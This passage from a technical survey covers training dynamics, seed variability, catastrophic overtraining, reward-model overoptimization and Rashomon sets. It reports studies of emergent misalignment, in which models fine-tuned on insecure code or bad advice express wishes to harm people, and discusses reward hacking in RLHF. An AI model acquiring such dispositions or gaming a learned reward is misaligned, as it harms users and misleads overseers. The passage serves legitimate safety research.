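This need not contradict the finding that networks retain what they learn first, because a network can keep its correct answers on ordinary images while coming to rely on more detailed evidence. Nakkiran and colleagues used ordinary images, and a late network still correctly classifies those that a linear classifier gets right. Belrose and colleagues used artificial images in which the simple statistics point to one class and the remaining detail does not.

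Language models show a similar order. Belrose and colleagues generated one set of texts from the frequencies of single word pieces and another from the frequencies of adjacent pairs. They tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, on both. The loss was lowest after roughly 64 to 256 steps, first on the single-piece texts and then on the pair texts. The loss then rose until about step 1,000 and fell after that, probably because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a text while reading it.

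Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the result to 1,418 models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV). The models' predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single words at first, then of pairs, then of progressively longer sequences of up to five words.

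### Why the order arises, and when it changes

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple solution as one that needs few hidden units, which can be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. The paper attributes the order of learning to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction.

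The smallest case is a network that represents a pattern of strength s by the product ab of two weights. For inputs of equal variance, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

When both of a pattern's weights in a two-layer linear network are near zero, they change slowly, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates. If both weights start at 0.001, the network half learns a pattern of strength 1 by time 7 and one of strength 0.2 by time 30. At time 10, it has learned 99.8% of the strong pattern and 0.03% of the weak one. A single-layer linear model would learn both at the same speed on these inputs.

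This order depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast optimiser that developers have used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update has equal size in all its main directions. In the example with two weights, a simplified version of Muon moves both weights at constant speed whatever the pattern's strength, so it finishes learning a pattern of strength s at time √s. This is 1 for the strong pattern and 0.45 for the weak one, so the model learns the weak pattern completely first.

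Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits to which they had added a bright pixel whose position revealed the label. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for much longer than when trained with Muon, where it used both cues from early on. Making the pixel brighter reversed stochastic gradient descent's advantage, because it then favoured the pixel as the stronger pattern.

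In one test, a network was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of seven input formats and seven output formats. Stochastic gradient descent found a solution that also worked for the other 35. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest. These networks are tiny, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown. If it carries over, an early checkpoint from Muon would contain partial versions of many patterns, while one from gradient descent would contain a few nearly complete patterns. Mao and colleagues did not include Muon in their image experiments.

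The word "simple" also has several meanings in this literature. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists some that are not equivalent, including varying smoothly and being made of few linear pieces. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, and that such patterns tend to look simple. The language-model results do not distinguish a preference for simple patterns from a preference for frequent ones, because single-word frequencies are both the simplest statistics and the ones with the most data. In the two-weight example, both patterns are equally simple, so the order in which they are learned comes from their strength.

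### Agreement between random seeds

A random seed determines a run's starting weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. At each size, one run came from the original Pythia models and the other nine were new. Every run lasted 143,000 steps.

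Models trained with different seeds reached similar final accuracy but differed in their answers to individual questions. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds rose to a kappa of about 0.7 at step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models disagree on 37.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that the early peak is an artefact of the models all starting with the same wrong default answer.

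Michaelov and colleagues report much closer agreement. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that their newly trained models assigned to words in ordinary sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, across seeds and across architectures. The two results are compatible because any two models that have learned which words are common will have highly correlated log-probabilities, and by step 80 these models had learned little else. Multiple-choice answers, however, depend on small differences between plausible options, and small models often assign those options nearly equal probabilities.

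Image classifiers fall between the two. Mao and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture made similar predictions on test images regardless of random seed, and that all the fully connected networks made the same kinds of mistakes.

Some seeds can also make a run go wrong. Among the 410-million-weight models, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of their weights differed from the other runs' long before their scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from such statistics, so the method would save little computing time.

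### What keeps changing after the scores level off

By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the PolyPythias models had nearly reached their final scores on most tests of how well their internal activations encode linguistic information, such as parts of speech. But agreement between their answers and those of the last model in the same run was only about 0.5, and it rose for the rest of training. It rose partly because the models were still learning, as accuracy on some questions was still improving, and partly because the measure must equal 1 at the last step.

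The internal activations kept changing too. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of successive checkpoints and compared the classifiers' directions. The angle between these directions, which can range from 0 to 90 degrees, was still about 20 degrees at the end of training. It roughly followed the step size, which shrank steadily after an initial warm-up, so the models may have settled because the steps got smaller rather than because they had reached a stable solution.

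As training continued, agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5, while each run became more consistent with its own final model. Late checkpoints of one run therefore agree with each other more than the final models of two runs do, at least on these questions.

Some of the movement in the weights late in training is back-and-forth motion that cancels out. *Extra-Merge* (2026) compared consecutive checkpoints from language-model pre-training with averages of several neighbouring checkpoints. The original checkpoints oscillated in weight space, with their movement spread over many directions, while averages of more than four checkpoints followed a nearly straight line in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight distance between two late checkpoints therefore overstates how far training has progressed between them, and averaging neighbours removes much of the excess.

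## Language models with similar scores and different behaviour

Developers choose language-model checkpoints by benchmark accuracy, by how well they fit a fine-tuning task, or by a learned judge's score. A checkpoint can match or beat its neighbours on any of these measures and still be worse in use. It may lose more of its abilities during fine-tuning, behave badly outside the task it learned, or give worse answers despite a higher score from the judge.

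### Longer pre-training, worse fine-tuned models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in one pre-training run of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the model's scores on standard tests of reasoning and common sense rose throughout the run, so anyone selecting by those scores would have kept the last checkpoint.

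Fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a data set of conversations with an assistant, reversed the order. The model with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training was over 2% worse on several of the same tests than the one with 2.3 trillion. It was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and performed about as well as a model with 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They tuned the step size of fine-tuning separately for each checkpoint and averaged three runs, so a badly chosen step size or one unlucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

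The reversal appeared on only some measures. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving the image scores but lowered the final score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

A model with 7 billion weights showed no reversal up to 3 trillion tokens. It had trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, and it is not known whether it would decline with more training. Developers trained Llama-3-8B, which is of similar size, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight.

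### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues attribute the reversal to two opposing trends. Longer pre-training improves the model, but it also makes a given change to the weights more damaging. To isolate the second trend, they trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text and added random noise to the finished weights. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models.

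For a fixed amount of noise, the damage grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens. At first the model without noise improved faster than the damage grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later the damage grew faster, and the noisy model's perplexity rose. With stronger noise, perplexity began to rise earlier in pre-training.

A two-layer linear network shows where the turning point comes from. As in the two-weight example of the previous section, it learns patterns one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. It represents a pattern of strength σ by a factor √σ in each layer. Learning the pattern lowers the loss by σ². Noise of variance γ² in every weight of one layer is multiplied by the √σ in the other, and with d inputs and d outputs this adds 2dγ²σ to the loss over both layers. Learning the pattern therefore changes the noisy model's loss by

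2dγ²σ − σ²,

which is an improvement only if σ exceeds 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, the threshold is 0.2. A pattern of strength 1 removes 1 from the loss and adds 0.2, while one of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.02. Since the weak patterns come last, pre-training past the threshold makes the noisy model worse at every further stage.

The same network can model fine-tuning, which changes the weights in particular directions. Suppose the new task needs a pattern at strength τ instead of σ. If the network has already learned the pattern, fine-tuning moves its strength to τ, which gives an error of (τ − σ)² on the original task. If the network hasn't learned it, fine-tuning leaves the strength at zero, and the error is σ². Having learned the pattern in pre-training therefore makes the error on the original task larger if τ is more than twice σ. If the new task needs no pattern at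 more than twice its old strength, longer pre-training never hurts in this model.

Springer and colleagues also analyse an explicit penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pre-trained network. The penalty raises the limit from 2σ to (2 + λ)σ, which delays overtraining, but the network also stops short of τ and learns the new task less well.

Their experiments on small language models showed the same trade-off. They fine-tuned models of 30 million weights on six data sets, choosing the best step size for the new task each time. Extra pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on general text for four of the data sets, and on the new task for two. Smaller steps could reduce the damage, but often made the models worse at the new task.

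### More tokens or smaller steps?

Later OLMo-1B checkpoints had trained on more tokens, but they had also just taken smaller steps, because the step size shrank during the run. Springer and colleagues partly removed this confound in their small models by giving each token budget its own run, in which the step size shrank to zero. Sensitivity still grew with the budget. However, the run with 128 billion tokens also took 32 times as many small steps as the one with 4 billion, so these runs don't fully separate the effect of more tokens from that of small steps.

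Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect mainly to the shrinking steps. Gradient descent with step size η tends to move towards regions where the loss curves more sharply, until the largest curvature reaches about 2/η. Above that, the steps become unstable. Smaller steps therefore allow training to reach sharper regions, where a given change to the weights does more damage.

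The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights whose developers held the step size constant for most of pre-training and then reduced it. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed flat while the step size was constant and rose steeply once the step size fell. The model also began to lose more of its abilities in fine-tuning at that point. Until then, training on more tokens had made little difference to this loss. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and most of their models have only 1 to 3 billion weights.

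They also found that the step size of fine-tuning matters even when the final training loss is the same. Across four models of a billion weights, larger steps reached a given fine-tuning loss with worse scores on general tests and with internal activations further from those of the original model. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the loss has slope 1 and curvature c along a step of length a. The step lowers the loss by a − ca²/2, while the activations drift in proportion to a. The drift per unit of loss removed is then proportional to

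1/(1 − ca/2).

With c = 1, this is 1.05 for a step of 0.1 and 2 for a step of 1. Only the product ca matters, so doubling the curvature of the pre-trained model has the same effect as doubling the step.

The reversal can also disappear when the move to the new task is gradual. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment and saw the decline under ordinary fine-tuning. They then gradually shifted the weight from the pre-training objective to the fine-tuning objective. With this method, performance held steady or rose with longer pre-training, and on Tulu, a set of instructions and answers, the last checkpoint gave the best result of all. Mixing in some pre-training text throughout fine-tuning also helped. The ranking of pre-training checkpoints therefore depends on how they are fine-tuned.

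*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related experiment that slightly disturbed fine-tuning runs and measured how far apart the resulting models ended up. Longer pre-training made the outcome more stable in small vision models, but not consistently in language models, where it sometimes reduced stability.

### Misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model expressed a wish to harm or dominate people when asked about other subjects. They named this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein studied when it appears during fine-tuning.

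Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a twin of each on secure code. They then asked both versions to complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In one pair, the twin's completion had the speaker end the friendship, while the completion from the model trained on insecure code had the speaker threaten the person with a gun. Another language model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The researchers counted a model trained on insecure code as misaligned if its average score was lower than its twin's by a statistically significant amount.

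Most models had two runs with different random seeds. Seven of the 23 runs ended misaligned. For each of these, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint with no significant difference from the twin, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had acquired by then.

| Model and seed | Task learned | Last checkpoint without detected misalignment, of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
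| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100.0% | Step 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100.0% | Step 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | Step 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | Step 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | Step 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | Step 28 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | Step 12 |

In five of the seven runs, the checkpoint retained at least 90% of the task performance. The task score alone would not have favoured an early checkpoint. In DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the score barely changed after step 8, while alignment deteriorated sharply.

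The pattern depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models ended misaligned, and none had a checkpoint that passed the test after 90% of the progress in training loss. On average, the last passing checkpoint came after 39% of that progress. The test sentences concern harm and safety, which is close to what the medical examples taught, so learning the task was nearly the same as failing the test.

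OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the step size to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of the task performance and lost 76.5% of the misalignment. With the number of steps unchanged, this is roughly equivalent to stopping a default run 3% of the way through. Smaller steps may also help apart from shortening the stopping time, as they did in the experiments of Rofin and colleagues.

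### How safe is a checkpoint that passes?

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the comparison with its twin gives a p-value of at least 0.05. A high p-value can mean either that the models are alike or that the test was too weak to tell them apart. For example, their DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run with seed 100 ended 1.34 points below its twin, a larger gap than in either run of Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21). But its p-value was 0.205, so it counted as unaffected, while both Qwen3-235B runs counted as misaligned.

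The gap and the p-value imply a 95% interval for the true gap of about −0.7 to 3.4 points. That includes the 3.06 points by which DeepSeek-V3.1 fell behind its twin with the same seed. The interval could not be this wide with 720 completions per model on a ten-point scale, so at least one model must have had far fewer in the comparison. This may be because the researchers excluded responses marked as code. A checkpoint that answers many of the sentences with code could pass mainly because few scores remain.

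Searching for the last passing checkpoint adds to the problem, because each checkpoint gets another chance to pass. Suppose five successive checkpoints are all misaligned and the test detects each with 80% probability. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A fresh set of prompts would correct for this selection, as with the highest validation score. A stricter rule would also require the whole interval to lie below a stated tolerance. Calling checkpoints equally acceptable requires a criterion of this kind.

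A checkpoint that passes one test can fail another. The second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base still passed the alignment test at step 36, but it passed TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, only up to step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs. In 11 of them, some checkpoint avoided the decline, and these checkpoints kept 99% of the task on average.

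Schreiber and Goldstein also tested early-stopped models with system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that told the model, for example, to be malicious or evil. The results differed between the two models that showed misalignment with both seeds. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and instruction | Secure-code twin | Stopped early | Fully trained |
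|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, three hostile or code-related prompts | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like its counterpart that was never trained on insecure code, whereas the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much more like the fully trained model. Qwen3-235B had seemed aligned in ordinary use, but it already had a tendency towards misalignment, which the right prompt brought out.

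Only these two of the 12 open models were misaligned with both seeds, and three more were misaligned with one. Severity increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), but the largest models drive that result, and the researchers warn that it may reflect differences between model families. The evidence that stopping early prevents the problem therefore comes from a few runs, though they cover three model families.

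Small models can also become misaligned when the training data are different. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) reliably produced broad misalignment in a model with 8 billion weights by training it on bad financial advice. They tried an explicit penalty in place of early stopping. Using a tool that decomposes a model's activations into many features, they found a small set of these that could switch the misalignment on or off. Their penalty is the squared amount by which fine-tuning pushes those features in the harmful direction, relative to the original model.

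Across six kinds of training data, the penalty cut misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%. But misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for much longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had come to rely on features or layers the penalty did not cover.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to raise the predicted reward. The reward model is imperfect, so its score can keep rising when people would no longer see an improvement.

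Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human judgements at every step. They let a large reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for people, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. The language model trained against a small one, and the large one gave its true score. They measured how far the model had moved by the KL divergence from its starting version, the average over its own answers of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. With d for the square root of this divergence, the true reward in reinforcement learning closely followed

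R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the starting model scores zero. The formula fails very close to d = 0.

The true reward peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd*. It falls back to its starting level at e·d*, about 2.7 times as far. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time. A run 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore lose the whole gain, if the formula holds that far. The learned reward can keep rising throughout.

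Models before and after the peak can also have the same true reward. With α = 2 and β = 1, the reward is 2 at both d = 1 and d = 4.9. The second model's divergence from the starting model is about 24 times as large, so the two models answer very differently even though people would rate them equally on average.

Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the decline in true reward. Language model size made little difference to when the decline began, and true reward peaked at almost the same divergence in models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights.

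### Does a penalty do more than stop the run early?

A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its starting version by subtracting λ times the KL divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty made the true reward level off earlier but did not change the true reward at any given divergence, an effect "akin to early stopping". The penalty also raised the learned reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between learned and true reward. They warned that the result might depend on the settings of the training algorithm, and used no penalty in their other experiments.

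In a simplified case, the equivalence is exact. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) studies a model that can give each possible answer any probability, for which the rise and fall of the true reward has an exact formula. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each answer at a rate equal to its learned reward r, apart from a common correction that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. At stopping time t, the probability of an answer is then proportional to

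p₀e^(tr),

where p₀ is its starting probability. With a penalty, the same formula holds, but with t replaced by (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. The penalised run follows the same path more and more slowly and comes to rest where an unpenalised run would be at time 1/λ. This is the pairing λ = 1/t that relates ridge regression to early stopping, but here the match is exact.

For example, suppose a model gives an ordinary answer with probability 69%, a good one with probability 30% and a bad one with probability 1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model assigns 0, 1 and 2.

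| Stopping time | Equivalent penalty λ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.62 | −0.29 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones. The bad answer gains probability faster, but its initial probability is so low that it matters only later. A penalty or an early stop can keep the model at the best point, but neither method identifies that point, because the learned reward rises throughout training.

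Later tests support part of the claim. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths and found that the true reward rose reliably only while the model stayed close to its starting version. An alternative method, which restricts the model to answers that the reward model can score reliably, avoided the decline in true reward even at larger divergences. Whether a change to the model is safe thus depends on its direction as well as its size, and the KL penalty limits only the size.

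Other evidence goes against a strict equivalence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained in several rounds and compared two schedules. One kept the original model as the reference and weakened the penalty to λ/i in round i. The other kept λ fixed but reset the reference to the current model after each round. In the simplified case, both schedules reach time i/λ by the end of round i, so they should produce the same model. In practice, the weakening penalty beat a fixed one, but resetting the reference did better still. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the model near the good region it found in the previous round. In real networks, then, the result depends on the path taken as well as the distance from the original model.

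*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, disagrees with Gao and colleagues more directly. It says that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues expected their finding to be sensitive to training settings, so both claims could be true, but for different set-ups.

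Some developers have since dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that worked without one, including one whose rewards came from fixed rules instead of a learned model. It also argues that correcting the reward is the more direct remedy, because a penalty only narrows the search and leaves the reward as wrong as before. This can be done by collecting new comparisons as the language model changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that k such rounds would add βd ln k to the true reward at distance d, if α and β stay the same from round to round. With β = 1 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 3.7, more than doubling the peak reward of 2.7 in the example with α = 2.

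## What it means for two models to be equally good

The language-model checkpoints in the previous section scored similarly on one measure but very differently on another, so calling two models equally good has no definite meaning until someone chooses the measure, the model to compare against and the size of difference that counts. Researchers make these choices explicit by defining a set of near-optimal models.

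### The near-optimal set

Breiman (2001) observed in *Statistical Modeling* that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 linear regressions that use exactly five of them, and usually many have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models are equally good, statisticians cannot determine which one generated the data.

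Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a precise form. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the expected loss of model f on new data, f₀ a reference model and ε a tolerance. The near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε}.

The set of equally good models depends on the model class, the loss, the reference and the tolerance. Only models in the class can belong to the set, so Breiman's set of five-variable regressions leaves out every regression with six variables, even one that predicts better.

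Whether two models are equally good depends on the loss used to compare them. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two classifiers that give the same yes-or-no answers in an artificial task with 400 cases. For one case, the first classifier gives a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. Their error rates are identical, but their logistic losses are 0.41 and 0.42, so a tight enough tolerance on logistic loss separates them. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) requires a model to be close to the best on several measures at once. Adding a measure can shrink the set of models that qualify but never enlarge it, and the set is empty if no model is close to the best on every measure.

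The reference can be a model other than the best one. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict how severe injuries are. Suppose the flowchart has a loss of 0.30 and the best model 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.02, the set includes every model with a loss up to 0.32 if the flowchart is the reference, but only up to 0.27 if the best model is. The lowest observed loss is partly due to luck, so using the model that achieved it as the reference leaves some equally good models out of the set.

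The set of near-optimal models grows very quickly with the tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) counts models by the pattern of yes-or-no answers they give on N records. For large N, the number of near-optimal patterns is roughly B^N, where B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 when every possible pattern qualifies. For 1,000 records, B = 1.1 gives about 10^41 patterns and B = 1.2 gives about 10^79.

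The same tolerance can be loose for one kind of model and strict for another. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's actions from traffic scenes and kept those with at least 95% of the best model's validation performance. All 100 tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks did.

Nobody can compute the expected loss on new data, so researchers substitute the average loss on a sample. The set of equally good models therefore also depends on the data, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out. Fisher and colleagues use the loss on the sample at hand, while Spieker and colleagues use a validation set. The training loss can't show which interpolating networks are equally good, because it is close to zero whether or not they predict new data well.

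### Tolerances and statistical tests

A fixed tolerance is based on how large a difference matters to the user, whereas a statistical test checks whether a difference can be detected in the available data.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 34 of them A is right and B is wrong, on 26 B is right and A is wrong, and on the other 940 they give the same answer. A's accuracy is therefore 0.8 percentage points higher. Only the 60 disputed questions affect this gap, and its standard error is

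√(60 − 8²/1000)/1000 = 0.77 percentage points.

The gap is about one standard error. If both models were equally likely to be right on a disputed question, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 26 would occur about 37% of the time. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, uses only the disputed cases. It is more sensitive than treating the two scores as separate samples, which ignores how often the models succeed and fail together. If A is right on 90.4% of the questions and B on 89.6%, that calculation gives a larger standard error of 1.34 points.

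With a tolerance of one point, B counts as near-optimal relative to A, since the observed gap is 0.8 points. But the 95% interval for the true gap runs from −0.7 to 2.3 points, so the data do not establish that it is below one point. It would take more than about 2,300 cases for the interval to extend less than one point either side of the observed gap, assuming the two models are truly tied and disagree on 6% of cases. A larger sample would not remove the disagreement, and even if A and B were equally accurate, the choice between them would still decide the answer in about 6% of cases.

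Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, connect the two approaches. They recommend a tolerance wide enough that the models within it probably include the one that would perform best in deployment, and suggest using confidence intervals to choose that tolerance. Such a tolerance shrinks as more data become available, whereas one based on the user's needs does not.

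### Ambiguity, discrepancy and churn

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement on individual cases among models of nearly equal overall performance. Marx and colleagues measure it relative to a baseline h₀, the model that a developer would otherwise deploy. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one near-optimal model gives a different answer from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if a single near-optimal model replaced it. With h ranging over the near-optimal set and 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise,

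ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, because a different model can supply the disagreement in each case. In an example from Marx and colleagues, two yes-or-no features divide 100 people into four equal groups, and the correct answer is "yes" for people with exactly one of the features. No linear classifier gets more than 75 people right, and four classifiers reach 75, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Every person gets a wrong answer from one of the four and a right answer from the others, so ambiguity is 100%.

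Two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most 2e + ε, where e is the baseline's error rate and ε is the tolerance. This bound is lower when the baseline is more accurate.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extend both measures to models that predict risks and count a prediction as changed if it moves by at least a chosen amount. The table gives their results for a change of at least 20 percentage points and a tolerance of 1% on the training loss.

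| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every patient in the apnoea data, some near-optimal model would substantially change the predicted risk, but no single near-optimal model would do so for more than 1.2% of patients. The first measure, ambiguity, matters more to a person who wants to contest a prediction, and the second, discrepancy, to a developer who is about to replace a model.

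Churn is the share of cases on which the old and new versions of a model give different predictions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy that is replaced by one with 91%. Churn is 1% if the new model corrects some errors and makes no new ones, but 19% if the two models never err on the same case.

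They trained networks on census, credit and mortgage data and tested whether ambiguity before an update predicts churn after it. Ambiguity was 2.1% to 5.3% when they trained the same kind of network from different random seeds. Churn was 0.7% to 2.9% when the new version had about 5% more training data, and 4.2% to 5.8% when it had twice as much. The ambiguous cases included 73% to 85% of those that changed after the small update, but only 47% to 68% of those that changed after the large one, so a developer can identify many of the vulnerable cases in advance. They conclude that ambiguity tends to exceed churn, but for these ordinary networks, churn after the large update was higher than ambiguity on two of the three data sets.

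They also prove that replacing the old model with another from the same randomised training procedure doesn't change the expected churn, because both models are drawn from the same distribution.

### The full set and the models that training reaches

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues can search the whole near-optimal set using integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each person, one program finds the most accurate classifier that labels that person differently from the baseline. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, the person counts towards ambiguity. A second program finds the classifier within the tolerance that disagrees most with the baseline, which gives the discrepancy.

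In a task of predicting rearrest for 5,380 people, the best linear classifier was wrong about 33% of the time. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Repeating the analysis with 1,100 logistic regressions, fitted in the ordinary way with penalties of different kinds and strengths, reduced ambiguity to 10% and discrepancy to 7%, because the full set contains many classifiers that ordinary fitting never produces.

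Adding a second criterion still left many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues tried to break ties by choosing the models with the smallest accuracy gap between African Americans and other groups, 102 models were within 1% of the best on that criterion.

No comparable search exists for neural networks. Their near-optimal sets contain infinitely many weight settings, since rescaling the weights around a hidden unit can leave every prediction unchanged. Researchers instead train a pool of networks and keep those that perform nearly as well as the best one. They call these networks the empirical Rashomon set.

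The full set is the right one for finding out whether any near-optimal model would treat a person differently, while the pool is better for estimating what would happen if the same team trained its model again. Marx and colleagues warn that a limited collection of models can reveal predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

The models in a pool also depend on what varies between the training runs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source varied, and further pools in which all three did. They did this for four batch sizes and five classification tasks, using small fully connected networks for spoken letters,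 handwritten digits and waveforms, and a 20-layer residual network for clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. They counted a network as near-optimal if its test accuracy was within a tolerance of the best in its pool, and tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

On the three non-image tasks, varying the initial weights usually produced the smallest near-optimal sets and the most disagreement. Varying the data order or dropout produced larger sets whose members agreed more often. For spoken letters, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when the initial weights varied and 0.8 to 1.1 points when dropout varied. Wider variation leaves fewer networks close to the best one. Varying all three sources together gave results close to those for initial weights alone.

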